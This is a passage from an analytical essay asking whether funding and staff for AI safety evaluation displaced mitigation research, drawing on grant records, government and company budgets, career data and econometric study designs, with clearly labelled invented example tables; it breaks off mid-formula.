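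Multi-year grants could account for part of the peak. The database records a grant's full value when the funder awards it, even if the recipient spends it over several years. For example, Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* records a three-year grant of $28,675,000 to the nonprofit FAR.AI in September 2025. Spread evenly, that is about $9.6 million a year, but a count by award date shows $28.7 million in 2025 and nothing afterwards. If the funder made several such grants in 2022, funding for other work would seem to collapse in 2024 while the recipients were still spending the money. Anyone could test this by spreading each grant evenly over its term.

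### Displacement through staff time

A shortage of grantmakers weakens the argument that evaluation used up the money, but it supports the argument that evaluation displaced other grants by taking up grantmakers' time. Cotra led the benchmark call when the team was very small. Suppose the call took half of one grantmaker's year, and that person could otherwise have made grants at a rate of $25 million a year. The call would then have displaced $12.5 million of other grants, a ratio of 0.5, even if the funder had plenty of money left. If the call took the whole year, the ratio would be 1.

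Luke Muehlhauser, who leads the funder's work on AI policy, describes this kind of trade-off in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026). He writes that when the funder hires one fewer grantmaker, the money that person would have moved usually sits in an account for another year. His team closed one of its open calls so that staff could spend their time looking for founders for new organisations.

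A commenter found this hard to believe because he could immediately name five organisations able to use another $10 million, including METR and Apollo Research. Muehlhauser replied that some organisations' extra projects fall short of the funder's standard and that others are waiting for someone to investigate them. The objection still has some force, because if staff time was the main limit, a few large renewals for groups the funder already knew would have been the quickest way to support mitigation research in 2024. The benchmark call may have taken up a lot of time without being the reason nobody made those renewals.

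### How far grants move researchers

Benchmark grants displace mitigation research only if they attract researchers who would otherwise have worked on mitigation. *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants* objects that at least two of the grants went to professors who build AI agents, and argues that such grants help make AI more capable. One of these grants was $1,045,620 to Princeton University for a software engineering benchmark. The grants are weak evidence against displacement, because a professor who builds agents would probably not have spent the time on safeguards.

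In *The Elasticity of Science*, Kyle Myers (2020) studied how much it costs to redirect scientists in another field, medical research. He used data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the field's main American funder, which regularly invites proposals on topics it has chosen. Myers measured how closely each scientist's earlier work resembled each topic, then looked at how decisions to apply varied with that similarity and the money on offer.

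Similarity mattered far more than money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect on applying of being at the 80th percentile. An earlier version of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that it would take a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year, to move a scientist by one standard deviation, which it called a qualitatively small difference. That implies an increase from about $330,000 to $1.3 million a year.

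If AI safety worked the same way, a $25 million call would move very few established mitigation researchers. It would mostly attract people who already did similar work, as the Princeton grant suggests. The published study also found that targeted grants may attract more productive scientists, which could offset their extra cost.

That price probably doesn't apply to AI safety, though. A biologist who changes topic may need new equipment, staff and years of background knowledge, while someone who trains language models to refuse requests already has most of the skills needed to test them. A standard deviation of similarity between NIH topics has no obvious equivalent in AI safety, and the move from mitigation to evaluation might be much smaller. Myers also studied scientists with established research records, while many people in AI safety are still choosing their first topic. The study's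 general finding, that calls mainly attract researchers whose work is already close to the topic, seems more likely to apply to AI safety than its dollar figures.

*How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice*, a study of researchers in several countries, reports that many described tailoring their topics and methods to what they expected to win funding. Some mentioned writing large proposals to bring in money and using a small part of it for the research they cared about. This is compatible with Myers's results, because changing a proposal is much easier than changing a career. A grant's title can therefore overstate how much the recipient's research has changed.

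The length of a grant may matter as well as its size. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) offered academics hypothetical grants with randomly chosen features. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but had no such effect on other researchers. Both longer and larger grants made people less concerned with speed. A benchmark grant of at most two years therefore suited quick projects better than a risky attempt at a new training method. A call for mitigation research on the same terms might have had difficulty attracting ambitious work.

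### What happened in 2025

The 2024 pattern did not last, at least in dollars. Coefficient Giving reports that its technical safety grants more than tripled, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million across more than 200 grants in 2025. Without the benchmark grants, the 2024 total was $21 million. Other grants therefore grew in 2025 unless evaluation received at least $136 million, or 87 percent of the total.

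That is very unlikely, because much of the growth came through a call for technical safety research in general. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) invited proposals in 21 areas. The funder planned to spend roughly $40 million over five months and said it could spend substantially more. It also continued to fund evaluation through a separate call, its *Request for Proposals* on improving capability evaluations.

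A recovery in other grants does not necessarily mean that mitigation research recovered. Five of the 21 areas clearly cover methods for making systems safer, including ways to erase dangerous knowledge from a model and alternatives to standard adversarial training. Several others are clearly evaluation, such as testing whether a model can hide dangerous behaviour. Many of the rest are interpretability, red-teaming or experiments on models that misbehave. The funder marked eight areas as favourites, but only one, alternatives to adversarial training, is plainly mitigation. If evaluation is defined broadly, much of the new money could have gone to it too.

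Sorting the 2025 grants by title, as Barnes did for earlier years, would not settle this. The three-year grant to FAR.AI covers a research team, fellowships and a governance team. If all of it belongs in the $157 million, classifying that one grant differently would move the shares by 18 percentage points. According to its *Grantmaking* page, FAR.AI also runs its own grant program with $12 million from Open Philanthropy, so the original grant's title is weak evidence of which research the money reached.

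The database also generally leaves out money that Open Philanthropy directs on behalf of other donors, and the organization warned that this made the database an increasingly inaccurate picture of its work. The *AI safety funder bulletin* counted 226 public AI safety grants for 2025 but had no total for the non-public ones. A useful recoding would split each grant between evaluation, mitigation and other work, which would require the proposals and budgets.

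The growth suggests that evaluation was not competing for a fixed budget. Mendel says the technical team tripled its headcount in a year and roughly tripled its grants, although it still had only three people investigating them. This fits the staffing explanation, but the funder had also decided that technical research had become more promising, which could have caused both increases. Larger grants for alignment followed in 2026, including $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient Giving calls this the funder's largest AI safety grant ever.

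### Records that would decide the matter

The funder's internal budget documents could settle much of what the public list leaves open, by showing whether the $25 million came out of a fixed allowance for technical safety. If it did, each benchmark grant left less for mitigation. But Coefficient Giving says it has historically tried to equalise the value of an extra dollar across all its causes, which include malaria and farm animal welfare, so money not spent on benchmarks might have gone to bed nets instead of mitigation. It also says it still faces some zero-sum budget decisions, so the documents would have to show which rule applied in 2024.

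Timesheets or calendars would show how many staff hours the benchmark call used. Rejected applications would show whether the funder turned away good mitigation proposals in 2024, and the reviewers' notes might record why. If the funder received hardly any good mitigation proposals, as Favaloro's remark suggests, a lack of money or staff time doesn't explain the shortage of mitigation grants.

Scores would be especially valuable. Suppose the funder ranks applications and pays for those above a line. An applicant who just clears the line is probably much like one who just misses it, so differences in what they do afterwards are mostly due to the grant. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Here is how it might look for 40 applicants on either side of the line in a benchmark call, followed for two years:

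| Person-years spent on | Narrowly funded | Narrowly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 30 | 10 |
| Mitigation research | 4 | 10 |
| Other work | 46 | 60 |

The grants added 20 person-years of evaluation and reduced mitigation research by 6 person-years, a displacement ratio of 0.3. Most of the added evaluation came from people who would otherwise have worked on something besides mitigation.

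The follow-up has to record more than whether people stayed in research. *Targeted, actionable and fair*, an interview study of applicants to the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, found that rejected applicants might change topic, retrain or resubmit the idea as smaller projects. The follow-up should therefore count someone who turns a rejected benchmark proposal into a small side project as still working on evaluation.

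This comparison measures only displacement of the applicants themselves. To measure displacement through the budget, researchers would also have to find mitigation proposals that would have been funded in 2023 but were rejected in 2024 because of the benchmark call. Suppose these proposals were worth $9 million, and a comparison of mitigation applicants near the funding line showed that a third of rejected projects found money elsewhere. The loss would be $6 million, or 24 cents for each dollar of the $25 million.

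The small number of grants is a serious obstacle. $25 million pays for 8 to 83 grants of $300,000 to $3 million each, and only some of them would be near the funding cutoff. If 5 of 10 narrowly rejected applicants went into mitigation research, compared with 2 of 10 who were narrowly funded, the difference would be 30 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −10 to 70.

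Open Philanthropy may not have had a clear cutoff between the proposals it funded and those it rejected. At the NIH, panels of scientists review applications by field, and the applications then compete for money by disease, as Myers explains in an appendix. One application can therefore be funded while a similar one is rejected, because one disease has a bigger budget. Grantmakers at Coefficient Giving, by contrast, often reshape a proposal before deciding on it. Mendel recalls someone asking for $10,000 of computing power and ending up, after several conversations, with $1 million for a far more ambitious project. A score for the original request would be of very little use in judging the project that the funder paid for.

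The 2025 call offers a better chance. Evaluators and mitigation researchers both applied to it, and every applicant began with a 300-word expression of interest. If the funder kept those statements, outside reviewers could score them now without knowing the outcomes, then look up what the applicants worked on next. The scores would be less precise than the NIH's, but researchers could still compare applicants who had started with similar proposals.

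## Government and company budgets

Open Philanthropy is only one funder, and since 2023 several governments have put money into evaluation too. A history of AI safety posted on LessWrong in 2026 tries to count all of this funding. It includes a table of 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, of which 79 are grants worth about $764 million in total, most of them sorted by research area. The table lists no evaluation grants before 2024 and about $96.7 million from then on, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025.

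| Source | Amount | What the money is |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's AI safety institute | $36.5 million | Five-year budget |
| Australia's AI safety institute | $19.7 million | Four-year budget |
| US institute | $10.0 million | Public money for 2024 |
| Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy | $10.0 million | Grants for the science of evaluation, 2025 |
| EU AI Office | $9.8 million | Public money |
| AI Safety Fund, run by an industry body | $9.2 million | Two rounds of grants for biological, cyber and agent tests |
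| Open Philanthropy | $1.5 million | Grants |

Government bodies account for $76 million of this, or 79 percent.

### Why the total is not spending on evaluation

The author counts a multi-year budget in full when a government announces it. If the Canadian and Australian institutes spend their money evenly, together they spend about $12 million a year, so by the end of 2025 they could have spent at most two years' worth, or $24 million of their $56 million. This correction alone lowers the total for 2024 and 2025 to about $65 million.

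The author also assigns each institute to a single research area. All the Canadian and Australian money counts as evaluation, however the institutes spend it, while the UK institute's $159 million counts as field-building. The UK figure includes £100 million ($125 million at the author's exchange rate) for the institute and the taskforce that preceded it. Moving that £100 million to evaluation would raise the original evaluation total to $222 million. Counting only the grants from Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Fund and Open Philanthropy would lower the total to about $21 million.

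The $1.5 million figure for Open Philanthropy is much too low. Barnes's count implies that it made roughly $19 million of evaluation grants in 2024 alone. The figures differ most likely because the author recorded Open Philanthropy's 2024 technical safety grants as a single total of $28 million and itemised only a few of them, so most of the benchmark grants are not assigned to a research area.

Smaller grants are missing too. *Regranting in 2026* describes a $190,000 grant that the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made in January 2024 with other donors' money. It went to a project writing a 3,600-question test of hazardous knowledge. The $96.7 million total doesn't include this grant, because the seven amounts in the table already add up to that figure. Another public database tracks more than 4,500 grants, though some of its amounts are estimates. Comparing the two lists grant by grant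 would show how much evaluation funding the shorter one omits.

The figure of zero before 2024 can't be right either, because METR's predecessor already had paid staff testing models in 2022. The author says the search covered recent years in far more detail than early ones, which would produce a jump around 2024 even if funding had risen steadily.

### Where the public money would otherwise have gone

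Even an exact total of government spending on safety evaluation would not show whether governments would otherwise have spent the money on mitigation research or on something outside AI safety. If a tenth of it would have gone to mitigation research, the displacement ratio for public money is 0.1.

The British government's stated reasons suggest a low ratio. According to *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the first step was to understand the capabilities and risks of advanced systems, which would then inform regulation. A government that wants information for writing rules has little reason to pay for a new training method instead. But officials wrote the document to present a decision they had already made, so it is weak evidence about the options they turned down.

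Governments have also paid for mitigation research through other bodies. The LessWrong table lists $74 million from ARIA, a British research agency, for a programme called Safeguarded AI, $20 million from the US National Science Foundation for research on safe learning systems, and $10 million from DARPA, the American defence research agency, for defences against deceptive inputs. These add up to $104 million, slightly more than the evaluation total. The agencies have their own budgets, so closing a testing institute would not automatically have given them its money. The budgets are less separate in Britain, where the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology funds both ARIA and the UK institute.

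The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had many other uses for money. It spent £27.7 million (about $35 million) on the Bletchley Park summit, according to its *Response* (2024) to a freedom-of-information request. That is nearly as much as Canada set aside for five years of its institute. If the realistic alternative to a testing institute was another summit, evaluation displaced no mitigation research.

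In a British spending review, the Treasury sets each department's budget for several years. The settlement and the letters behind it could show whether a department received extra money for AI safety or had to find it within its existing budget. They would probably not show what the department would have cut or funded instead.

Business cases are more promising. British departments normally have to write one before a large project, comparing the preferred option with alternatives, including carrying on as before. The displacement ratio for that money is probably near 0 if officials considered only testing bodies of different sizes, but it could be near 1 if a research programme on safeguards came a close second. Submissions to ministers, in which officials set out choices and recommend one, could show which alternatives were considered before officials narrowed the list.

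Anyone can request these papers under freedom-of-information law, but the wording matters. The summit request asked for one existing number, and the answer came in 18 days. Another request asked about the budget for the UK institute's staff to attend an event and got no figure, because officials had not settled the budget. A good request would name the document, such as the options appraisal for the £100 million taskforce. The department could still refuse under the exemption for policy advice, but it would have to weigh the public interest in disclosure.

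The US institute sits inside NIST, the federal standards agency, which also does other AI research. If Congress added $10 million to NIST's budget for the institute, the money was new to the agency. If NIST had to take the money from its existing budget, other work lost funding, and the agency's budget papers might show which work.

Comparing countries with and without an institute would be less reliable. A government worried enough about AI to found an institute is also more likely to fund research on safeguards, so evaluation would seem to increase mitigation research even if it had no effect.

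### What AI companies disclose

AI companies employ many of the field's researchers, and their spending is far larger than these public sums. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts the company's spending on computing power and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is over $100 million a day, which is more than the entire evaluation total in the LessWrong table.

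Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company uses its computing power. Safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power for AI research and development from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Even if research and development accounted for only a fifth of the company's spending that quarter, 6 percent of that fifth would be about $120 million.

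The 6 percent is a single figure for all safety research, so it doesn't show the split between evaluation and mitigation. It also covers only eight days, and the figure could be very different in the week before a model release, when testers are busiest, than in the week after.

Anthropic described the estimate as conservative, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The company left out work that improves both safety and capability, and the computing power for safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous use. These exclusions probably remove more mitigation than evaluation. For example, training a model on human feedback may not count because it can make the model both safer and more useful.

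Anthropic also cautioned that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so its share of computing power is a poor measure of total effort. The company chose this measure anyway because it considers computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

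Other company documents are even less useful. System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, describe tests and safeguards. But neither they nor safety frameworks, such as responsible scaling policies, normally report how much staff time the work took. If a system card has 100 pages on tests and 20 on safeguards, that may only be because test results take up more space. Anthropic's *Research* page lists 50 posts from its Alignment team and 39 from its Frontier Red Team, which stress-tests models, but one post might represent a week's work and another a year's. A promise of resources, such as OpenAI's pledge of computing power to its Superalignment team, doesn't show how much was used.

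Anthropic has enough cash to pay evaluators without canceling a safeguards project. On October 26, it filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus required before it sells shares to the public. Using that filing, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Its managers could nevertheless choose to set a tight safety budget, and Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety.

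Computing power is scarcer, but a company could run more safety tests on chips that would have served customers, without taking any from mitigation research. In the baseline of *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a company that takes extra computing power for safety only from customers gets almost all the available benefit, with a probability of catastrophe within one percentage point of that under the best tested rule that also cuts capability research. Experienced researchers are harder to find elsewhere, so displacement inside companies is more likely to show up in staff time than in money.

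### The minimum useful disclosure

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose regular reports on computing power to verify a slowdown in AI development. Companies would log every job with its owner and the chip hours it used, convert different chips to a common unit, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the totals. Each report would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classed as not advancing capabilities. The reports would start as part of the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, then move to a channel with real liability, such as financial filings.

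The logs would be very useful for studying displacement, but the published categories would not. Dean and Larsen put evaluations under "internal inference", along with coding agents and some steps in training. They also count any work that advances capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety, so some mitigation research would be left out of the safety total. They think extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6 percent when companies try to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all computing power, the error could be larger than the 4 percent that their example company uses for research unrelated to capabilities.

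In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) deliberately accept similar errors. They would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than count capabilities research as something else, and they treat activities that use little computing power as negligible. That makes sense for slowing AI down, but a study of displacement has to count work such as a team of 20 people developing safeguards on a few chips.

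A company would therefore need to report staff time as well as computing power, for each safety team and each year since 2022. Staff time should be in full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is the work of one person employed full time. Teams that do both kinds of work should estimate how they divide their time. The company should also record who moved between teams and whether it filled their old posts. For an invented company, the staff figures might look like this:

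| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation staff (FTE) | 20 | 50 |
| Mitigation staff (FTE) | 60 | 65 |
| People who moved from mitigation to evaluation during the year | 0 | 12 |
| Their old posts still empty at the end of the year | 0 | 9 |

Both kinds of work grew in the first two rows, but evaluation could still have displaced mitigation research. If the company would have kept those nine people in mitigation research without the growth in evaluation, it would have had 74 mitigation researchers instead of 65. The displacement ratio would be 9/30, or 0.3.

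For computing power, the company should state how much each team used and whether it came out of the safety budget.

Companies may not want rivals to know the size of their teams, but they could publish percentages or release the numbers a year late. Anthropic also plans to embed outside evaluators from several organisations, with about as much access to internal data as its own risk assessment teams have. These evaluators could check the split between evaluation and mitigation, but they are not the most neutral judges of whether evaluation gets too large a share, because it is their own field.

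### Legal duties to assess risk

Companies may also do more evaluation because the law requires it. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and to assess and mitigate serious risks. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments.

These laws could pull staff towards evaluation, even though the EU's rules also require mitigation. A regulator can easily check whether a company ran a test and wrote up the result, but judging whether a safeguard is good enough is much harder. A manager with one free researcher and a filing deadline will probably assign her to the tests. But if a test reveals a serious risk, the law may require the company to develop a better safeguard, which would increase mitigation research.

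The legal duties can displace mitigation research only if they add to researchers' work. Leading companies were testing for dangerous capabilities before either law applied, and some of the new work is paperwork that lawyers and compliance staff can do. Researchers studying displacement could ask team leaders which tests they would have dropped without the laws, and count only the time spent on those.

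A comparison between companies would be harder to manipulate. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, so some developers fall under the stricter rules and others don't. Suppose that after the rules took effect, the average covered company added 15 evaluators and 4 mitigation researchers, while similar companies outside the rules added 5 and 8. The estimated effect of the law would be 10 more evaluators and 4 fewer mitigation researchers per covered company, or 0.4 mitigation researchers lost for each evaluator added. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the law, which is doubtful because the covered companies are mostly the largest and fastest-growing. They also knew about the rules long before August 2025 and may have hired early.

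Comparing different risks within the same company avoids some of these problems. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI singles out a few risks for assessment, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. If the law is moving staff into evaluation, the balance of work should shift further towards evaluation for those risks than for others the company works on. Researchers would have to use task records rather than team names, since a company with a legal duty to assess risk has an incentive to rename its red team the risk assessment team.

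## Career records of safety researchers

Companies could report how many of their staff moved between evaluation and mitigation research, but they don't. Outsiders can reconstruct some of these moves from researchers' LinkedIn profiles and published papers. Several people have collected such data, but none recorded what type of research each person did before and after changing jobs, the information a study of displacement needs most.

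### A count of the whole field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (Stephen McAleese, 2025) lists 67 active organisations that do technical AI safety work, with about 604 FTE in total. It labels three of them "Evals": the UK institute with 50 FTE, METR with 31 and Apollo Research with 19. Together they have 100 FTE, or 17 percent of the total.

The true share of evaluators is probably higher, because McAleese gave each organisation a single label. All 40 FTE at Anthropic count as interpretability, although the company has its own red team. The table has no label for mitigation. The closest is AI control, which covers 11 FTE at two organisations.

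A single label also goes out of date. Apollo Research is building a monitoring team and a product that watches coding agents in real time, according to its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026). An Apollo employee who leaves evaluation for that team has moved to mitigation, but still counts as an evaluator in a table like McAleese's.

The table is even less useful for measuring trends, because McAleese assumed that every organisation has had its current number of staff since it was founded. The table dates all three evaluation organisations from 2023, so the number of evaluators jumps from 0 in 2022 to 100 in 2023 and then stays there. Redwood Research, which works on AI control, has 10 FTE in every year from 2021. The table would look the same if Redwood had started with 20 and lost half of them to METR.

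The table implies that 56 people worked in the field in 2015, but 30 of those are Google DeepMind's present-day safety staff. One reader who remembered the field then thought it had at most 30 people, and McAleese agreed that the table's figure was too high. The 2022 version of the count gave about 300 FTE for that year, on the assumption that organisations grow steadily from one person. Adding up the organisations in the new table that existed in 2022 gives 386. The field outside the three evaluation organisations had 504 FTE in 2025, so it grew by 68 percent in three years if it started at 300, or by 31 percent if it started at 386.

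The staff numbers are also rough. McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he called an intuitive guess. A reader noticed that he had only ever revised his estimates for past years upwards, and suggested that the current total might be 50 to 100 percent too low.

### Surveys of fellowship alumni

Fellowships have better records of individuals. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected the LinkedIn profiles of 647 participants in nine AI safety and governance fellowships. About 80 percent still worked in AI safety. Clay had no formal definition of AI safety work and admitted to "eyeballing it a bit". The profiles also cover only people who mentioned the fellowship on LinkedIn, and someone who left the field may well have removed it.

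Even an exact 80 percent would be weak evidence about displacement, since a fellow who gives up safeguards work to write benchmarks is still working in AI safety. But the profiles could be a good starting point for a better data set. They already contain names and job histories, and Clay offers the raw data to people with a good reason to use it. Someone would have to add the type of research.

The largest group in Clay's data, 218 people, came from MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors. MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in 2024, and 72 (46 percent) replied. Of these, 49 percent were working or interning on "AI alignment/control" and 29 percent were doing alignment research independently. The first category includes safety jobs at the big AI companies. Evaluators and mitigation researchers could both have ticked it.

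MATS ran another survey in the third quarter of 2025, with 123 responses. It recorded alumni's type of employer, their publications and any funding they had received since the fellowship. The employer categories must overlap, because 94 percent of the 18 respondents from the most recent cohort count as working at an AI safety organisation and 100 percent as working at a frontier AI company. These categories don't show which alumni do evaluation. MATS also warns that alumni chose whether to take part and that successful ones were more likely to, so it treats the results as an upper limit on the programme's effects.

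These surveys would be much more useful if they also asked alumni what kind of research they were doing in each year since 2022. Alumni could choose from the tracks MATS already uses to sort its mentors, which in the winter of 2024–25 were oversight and control, evaluations, interpretability, governance and strategy, and agency (the theory of how goal-directed systems behave).

### Online profiles and job adverts

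Economists who study other workers have already built a data set close to the missing one. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) reconstructs how AI workers moved between companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. The researchers labelled each job rather than each person, so someone could be an AI worker one year and not the next, and counted the moves from each company to every other.

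The same method could track moves between mitigation and evaluation, with some changes. The study stops just as the evaluation boom begins, and it leaves out moves within a company. It also identifies AI jobs by keyword, which would often fail for safety research. One person in the 2024 MATS survey was about to join Anthropic as a "Member of Technical Staff" to work on model organisms. An evaluator or someone training the next Claude could have the same title.

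Profiles also cover some people better than others. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026), a search for machine learning researchers at consulting firms, warns that LinkedIn coverage may be poor in some regions and that a CV is a noisy guide to what someone can do. Its central estimate was 1,121 people with strong research skills, with an 80 percent interval of 252 to 3,165. A study of displacement would need to establish only what people work on, which is easier than judging their skill, but it would still need papers, team pages or the researchers themselves to fill the gaps.

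Job adverts show demand for researchers before anyone changes jobs. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) collected all 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations on June 17, 2026, from the employers' hiring systems. About four jobs (6 percent) were open to people early in their careers, and 46 percent had explicitly senior titles. The snapshot sorts roles by seniority but doesn't separate evaluation from mitigation.

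A series of snapshots would be more informative. If adverts for mitigation researchers used to disappear after two months and now stay up for eight, mitigation teams are probably struggling to hire. That would fit displacement, especially if the delays grew most at organisations that recruit from the same pool as evaluation teams. But some employers leave an advert up permanently, and many senior researchers are hired through personal contacts without an advert.

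### The missing data set

The data set that would help most has one row per person per year. Here are four rows for two invented people:

| Person | Year | Employer | Type of work | Previous field | Seniority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | Company X | Mitigation | Machine learning | Junior |
| A | 2024 | Company X | Evaluation | Mitigation | Junior |
| B | 2023 | University | Biosecurity | Biology | Senior |
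| B | 2024 | Government institute | Evaluation | Biosecurity | Senior |

Most existing records miss moves like Person A's, because a researcher can make them without changing employer or job title. Seniority matters because when an experienced researcher leaves, several junior researchers may lose their supervisor. A shortage of such supervisors came up as a major bottleneck when MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025.

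The work is manageable. If the field has about 600 people, one row per person per year comes to at most 2,400 rows over four years, plus some for people who left. Profiles would supply each person's employer and seniority. Papers and archived team pages would suggest the type of work, which coders could label using the same written rules as a study of projects. Each person could then check their own rows. The data should include everyone who worked on AI safety in 2022, wherever they are now, so that it doesn't miss former members of OpenAI's Superalignment team or people who left the government institutes.

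Privacy is an obstacle. Clay releases the fellowship data case by case because it contains personal information, and a file with everyone's job history would be even more sensitive. A university could hold the file and publish only the totals.

### How economists tracked mathematicians between fields

Mathematics offers a good precedent for this kind of data set. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians, about a tenth of them all, emigrated, and around a third of those who left settled in the United States. They specialised in certain fields, such as differential equations, so American mathematicians in those fields suddenly had many new competitors while others had hardly any.

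In *Cognitive Mobility* (2015), Borjas and Doran used publication records to study how researchers change topic. Their database covered every paper by American mathematicians from 1940 to 2009, over 700,000 in all, and listed each paper's author, year and field (one of 73). They called the ten most popular fields in the Soviet Union "Soviet-style" and grouped the Americans who had started before 1992 by whether their first paper was in one of those fields.

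Americans who had started in Soviet-style fields moved away from them. The share of their later papers in other fields was 30 to 35 percent before the influx and about 50 percent by 2005. Those who had started elsewhere hardly changed. After adjusting for experience and individual differences, the gap between the groups widened by about 12 percentage points.

Comparison with other countries suggests that the émigrés caused only part of those 12 points. Mathematicians in the rest of the world also moved away from Soviet-style fields, though by about 3 points less than the Americans. Other countries had received émigrés too, but fewer. Weighted by earlier publications, the influx raised the supply of mathematicians by 3.4 percent in the United States and 2.0 percent elsewhere. Borjas and Doran assumed that everything else affected all countries alike. If so, the extra 1.4 percent of supply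 caused the extra 3 points of movement, the whole American influx caused about 7.5, and the other 4 or 5 points would have happened anyway.

New American mathematicians also moved away from Soviet-style fields. In 1989, 32.7 percent published their first paper in one of these fields, but by 2007 about 22 percent did. The fall after 1992 was 5.5 percentage points larger than in the rest of the world. A study that followed only established researchers would have missed this shift. In AI safety, where so many people are new, such a study could miss most of any displacement.

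The rise in mathematicians trying a new type of field came around five years after the influx. AI researchers publish much faster than mathematicians, but a study covering only 2023 and 2024 might still end too early to show a similar change.

The 12-point and 7.5-point figures don't transfer to AI safety, because the émigrés increased the supply of researchers and pushed people out of crowded fields, while the evaluation boom largely increased demand, with new jobs and money that pulled people in. If thousands of outsiders later crowded into evaluation, some of the original evaluators might leave for mitigation, which would reduce displacement.

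Borjas and Doran's method applies to AI safety better than their numbers do. Researchers could similarly sort people by their first safety paper and compare those whose skills suit evaluation with those whose skills don't. Someone who spent 2021 attacking language models to make them more robust could become an evaluator very quickly, while someone who proved theorems about idealised agents probably couldn't. If the boom in evaluation displaced mitigation research, the rate at which people left mitigation should have risen more after 2022 for the first group than for the second.

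A companion study of output, *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012), found that existing American mathematicians produced less and that the émigrés' work filled the gap. It found no evidence that total output grew greatly, which corresponds to a displacement ratio not far from 1. But universities had a limited number of posts, and Borjas and Doran caution that the effects could have been very different in a competitive labour market. AI safety employers were adding posts throughout the boom, so newcomers didn't have to take anyone's place.

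### Where 100 evaluators came from

Suppose that someone builds the data set and finds 100 people who became evaluators because of the boom. Of these, 20 came from mitigation research, 50 from security or biology and 30 straight from university. It would be natural to conclude that the displacement ratio is 0.2. But the same 100 careers are compatible with much lower and much higher figures:

| Previous field | Evaluators | Mitigation researchers lost, low case | Mitigation researchers lost, high case |
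|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigation research | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Security or biology | 50 | 0 | 5 |
| New graduates | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 5 | 40 |
| Displacement ratio | | 0.05 | 0.40 |

In the low case, employers refilled 15 of the 20 vacated posts with people from outside mitigation research, and none of the other evaluators would have gone into mitigation. In the high case, employers refilled none of the posts, 15 of the graduates had turned down mitigation jobs that then stayed empty, and five of the security specialists had been about to join a safeguards team.

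The count of 20 could overstate displacement, because other people may have filled some of the vacated posts, and some of the 20 may have been about to give up on mitigation anyway, for example because they couldn't solve the problem they were working on. It could also understate displacement, because career records show a graduate's first job but not the jobs she could have had instead.

If a safeguards team replaces a lost researcher with someone from another safeguards team, the vacancy moves to the second team. The loss disappears only when someone from outside mitigation takes one of the posts. A study therefore has to follow each vacancy until an outsider fills it or the employer stops trying to fill it.

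The evidence on how easily outsiders could fill these posts is mixed. For *How much technical talent is there?*, researchers approached 97 consulting firms about a work trial. Twenty applied, eight took part, and five got at least a conditional recommendation for technical AI safety work. This suggests that some usable talent exists outside the field, but the sample is very small, and winning a contract is different from replacing a permanent researcher. The large share of senior roles in the AIS Hiring Snapshot suggests that many vacancies would be hard to fill with beginners.

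The same shortage of junior jobs makes the high case less likely for graduates, because if mitigation teams were hiring hardly any beginners, most of the 30 would have had no mitigation offer to turn down. But the snapshot is from 2026, and the graduates who matter most were looking for work in 2023 and 2024.

### Asking evaluators what they turned down

The simplest way to learn what evaluators would otherwise have done is to ask them. If a survey asked only for their second choice of job, someone at METR might truthfully name Apollo Research, which wouldn't show what she would have done without the evaluation boom. The survey should rule out other evaluation jobs by asking, "If there had been no evaluation jobs when you took yours, what would you have done?"

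The survey should then ask each person which job offers they had at the time, including the employer, type of work and date of each offer. It should also ask people who came from mitigation research whether anyone replaced them. These answers would fill in most of the transition table.

It doesn't take many people. The usual formula for the number of responses needed to estimate a percentage is

n₀ = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / e²

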